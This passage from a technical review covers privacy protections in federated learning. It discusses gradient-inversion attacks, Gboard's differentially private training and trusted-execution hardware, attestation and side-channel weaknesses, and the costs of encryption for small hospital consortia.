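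Adding Gaussian noise to the shared gradient reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried. This is the most encouraging result for a defender, but it may be largely due to the attack's strict checks, which allow a mismatch of only about half a percent. DAGER failed under small amounts of noise for a similar reason, and TIGER then recovered much of the text from equally noisy gradients. TIGER attacks a single client's gradient, and nobody has yet adapted it to an average over many clients. Shrikanth and colleagues state no ε for their noise and didn't measure its effect on the model's accuracy, so a federation can't use their test to choose how much noise to add.

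## 2023 to 2026: protection in deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far simulate about ten clients. Google trains the models in its keyboard, Gboard, on the typing of millions of real people, and publishes how much noise it adds and the resulting ε. The models suggest the next word, finish phrases and choose between the words someone may have meant.

### Gboard's language models

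*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty such models. In a typical round, 6,500 phones train the model and clip their updates, and Google's server combines the updates and adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers all the data on one device, so a person who takes part with two phones gets weaker protection. It holds against anyone who sees the global models, including those sent out during training, but not against Google, which users have to trust to add the noise.

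Only two models, for English in the United States and Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. For the others, the protocol did not stop the server from reading each phone's update before it added noise. The models begin with a table of word embeddings, the layer from which Melis and colleagues identified the words in a batch. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy, and often whole sentences. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

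The large rounds allow more noise with little effect on the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones at a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones at a multiplier of 7, and the models were about equally accurate. The noise on the average is proportional to the multiplier divided by the number of phones, which is about 0.0011 in both cases. The larger round therefore protects each phone with 13 times as much noise without making the average noisier.

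The number of phones available to train each language's model also matters, because a phone that takes part more often reveals more. At 6,500 phones per round, Portugal's roughly 830,000 eligible phones would be used up after 128 rounds, while Brazil's 16.6 million would last for more than 2,500. In 2023, ε ranged from 4.49 to 13.69 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, with Portugal's next-word model at the weak end of that range. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had more than 30 models with such guarantees by February 2024. The strongest guarantee, for a Brazilian model, reached ε = 0.994 by using more than 12,000 phones per round and letting each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

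McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, lowered ε further with noise that partly cancels from one round to the next. They give these values for models that choose between likely words:

| Model | Estimated eligible phones | ε at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.23 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 8.9 million | 2.74 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 4.0 |
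| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 8.19 |

Gboard's model for Spanish in Mexico launched at ε = 11.58, despite an estimated population of ten million phones. It used the same noise as an English model with ε = 4.84, so the difference must come from the number of rounds and how often each phone joined. By May 2025, Google had replaced every Gboard language model that had been trained by federated learning without differential privacy.

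Xu and Zhang call an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong, but the two levels limit membership inference very differently. An attacker trying to tell whether a given phone took part can be right at most 73% of the time at Brazil's ε of 0.994, and at most 99.97% of the time at Portugal's 8.19. The published values leave out the privacy loss from tuning the training settings and from choosing which version of a model to launch.

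### Training inside sealed hardware

Google has since changed who can see the phones' contributions by using trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that keep their memory hidden from the machine's owner. In a step called attestation, the chip also signs a report containing a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, so that outsiders can check which program is running. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) named this hardware as a future option. Google then used it to find new words for the keyboard's dictionary, according to *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024).

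By 2026 it was training Gboard models the same way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones no longer train anything. They upload their training data, encrypted, and the training happens on Google's servers:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
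2. The phone checks that this entry is in the log, along with the software of the key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware.
3. The phone encrypts its data and ties them to that one list of permitted programs.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to sealed hardware that proves it is running a program on the list.
5. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the noisy result.

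The key service also has to prevent Google from running a round twice, because averaging the two results would remove part of the noise. For example, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 may resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205. Resuming from an earlier state would release the model of round 200 again.

Collecting the data first also solves practical problems. Under the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days a Japanese model trained, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Because the program holds all the uploads, it can also space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training an English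 model, each phone contributed at most three times, compared with up to eight before.

Less repetition means less noise for the same guarantee. Daly and colleagues tested the result on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of corrected words stayed about the same, while the privacy loss, measured in zCDP rather than ε, fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Google's conversions for earlier models suggest these values correspond to an ε of about 7.5 and 4.1.

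At 7.5, the guarantee would allow an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to find nearly every phone that took part, but at 4.1 the attacker can find at most about 6% of them. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far the system has handled models of up to 10 million parameters, and much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the sealed hardware.

### Trust in the chip, the code and the host

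In this design, the server has no client model to attack. Google sees only which uploads go into each round and the noisy results, not the contents of the uploads. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) had envisaged a more cautious version, in which phones would still do the training and sealed hardware would only combine their updates. Uploading the data makes the system simpler but a breach worse, because someone who breaks the sealed hardware gets what people typed, whereas someone who broke into the old server got updates and had to infer the data from them.

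The protection therefore depends entirely on the chip's signature. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed how to forge that signature for AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, sold as EPYC Milan. Using only software and control of the host machine, an attacker can extract the secret from which these processors derive their signing keys, then sign a report for any firmware version. Google's system uses both SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, TDX. Its published rules set minimum firmware versions, a kind of check that a forged report would pass. The attack would matter to Gboard's users only if the system accepts chips of that generation.

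Attackers with physical access can also tap the memory of a running server. SecurityWeek reports that one such attack, TEE.fail, works on the latest sealed hardware from both Intel and AMD. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because the product is not meant to withstand physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer who fears hackers, but less reassuring when the party to guard against owns the building where the server runs.

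Sealed hardware can also leak through side channels, traces of a computation visible from outside, such as its timing. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all at Google, 2026) describes what an insider could learn from the length of encrypted messages. Suppose a query counts users by app and phone type, and the insider has filled the data with fake Android users before one real upload arrives. In early versions of the system, the encrypted partial result would be 190 bytes long if the real user used Reddit on Android, and 217 if they used it on an iPhone.

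Bell-Clark and colleagues now pad the messages to a random length. They also propose a way to hide how much memory a program uses, but leave four other channels to future research:

- when machines send each other messages
- which data a program reads and writes
- which instructions it fetches
- which parts of its memory change

Their paper covers counting queries and not model training, which sends different messages and would need its own analysis.

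The published code is easier to check, but operators may load extra settings, and private code that processes one user's data at a time, without publishing them. Daly and colleagues argue that an auditor can see from the public program that these inputs can't weaken the guarantee, if side channels are ignored. A phone's owner still depends on the phone's software to check the log before uploading anything.

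### A few hospitals or banks

Daly and colleagues briefly mention that other groups have trained models on the records of several hospitals and on the payments data of several banks. They give no privacy parameters for these projects, and Gboard's method would not work with so few participants. To keep the noise on the average at Gboard's level, ten hospitals would have to cut the noise multiplier from 7 to about 0.011. A hospital's largest permitted update would then be about 93 times the standard deviation of the noise, so anyone who saw the average could tell whether that hospital had taken part. If the hospitals kept the multiplier at 7, the average would be 650 times as noisy as Gboard's.

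Hospitals could instead hide individual patients, which needs less noise because each hospital has thousands of them, but this still greatly reduced accuracy in the experiments by Naseri and colleagues. Sealed hardware would stop the server from reading each hospital's model, and the hospitals' engineers could check the attestation themselves, but the released model would still be an average of only a few hospitals' models.

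Encryption is the other option for small groups. An October 2026 news story, *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026), put its overhead at up to 1,200%. Zorz took the figure from *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026), a summary of a doctoral dissertation at Istanbul Technical University. The summary takes it from a paper that Yüksel and a co-author published in the journal *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*.

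The experiments used a public collection of 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients, divided up to imitate several institutions. Each sent its updates under homomorphic encryption, and the cost depended on who held what:

| Division of the data | Extra computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 97.8% |
| Different patients, plus one party with heart data on all of them | 58% | 98.2% |
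| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 99.9% |
| A mixed division in which one party holds heart data on all patients and the diagnoses, and also runs the server | 1,200% | 97.1% |

A group of hospitals training a diagnostic model together is usually in the first row, with 30% extra computation, which a hospital can manage. Few consortia would choose the arrangement that adds 1,200%, bringing the total to 13 times the original computation. Zorz points out that these hospitals were simulated and expects the overhead to be higher in real ones, because their data and networks are messier.

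The accuracies are a poor measure of the effect of encryption. A model trained on the pooled, unencrypted data scored 98.5%, less than the encrypted model in the third row. Encryption can't improve a model, so the differences must come largely from how the data were divided. The encryption protects only against a server that follows the protocol.

### Attacks and audits on live systems

Google's papers show that a keyboard with millions of users can train under a device-level guarantee without typing getting noticeably worse, but they don't show that nobody has misused the updates. Google's papers, Suliman and Leith's abstract and Yüksel's summary document no attack that recovered data from the users of a live federation. This is weak evidence of safety, because a curious operator would run such an attack on its own computers, using updates that clients had sent anyway, and the clients would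 see nothing unusual.

The same sources report no outside audit. Under the old system, an outsider could, with considerable effort, examine the software on a phone but had no way to check what the server did. Google's newer systems make that check possible. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), which describes a system for studying how people use AI tools, promises that outsiders can detect violations without the provider's cooperation. Daly and colleagues make the training programs public in the same way, so an auditor doesn't need a participating phone, but they don't name anyone who has done the check.
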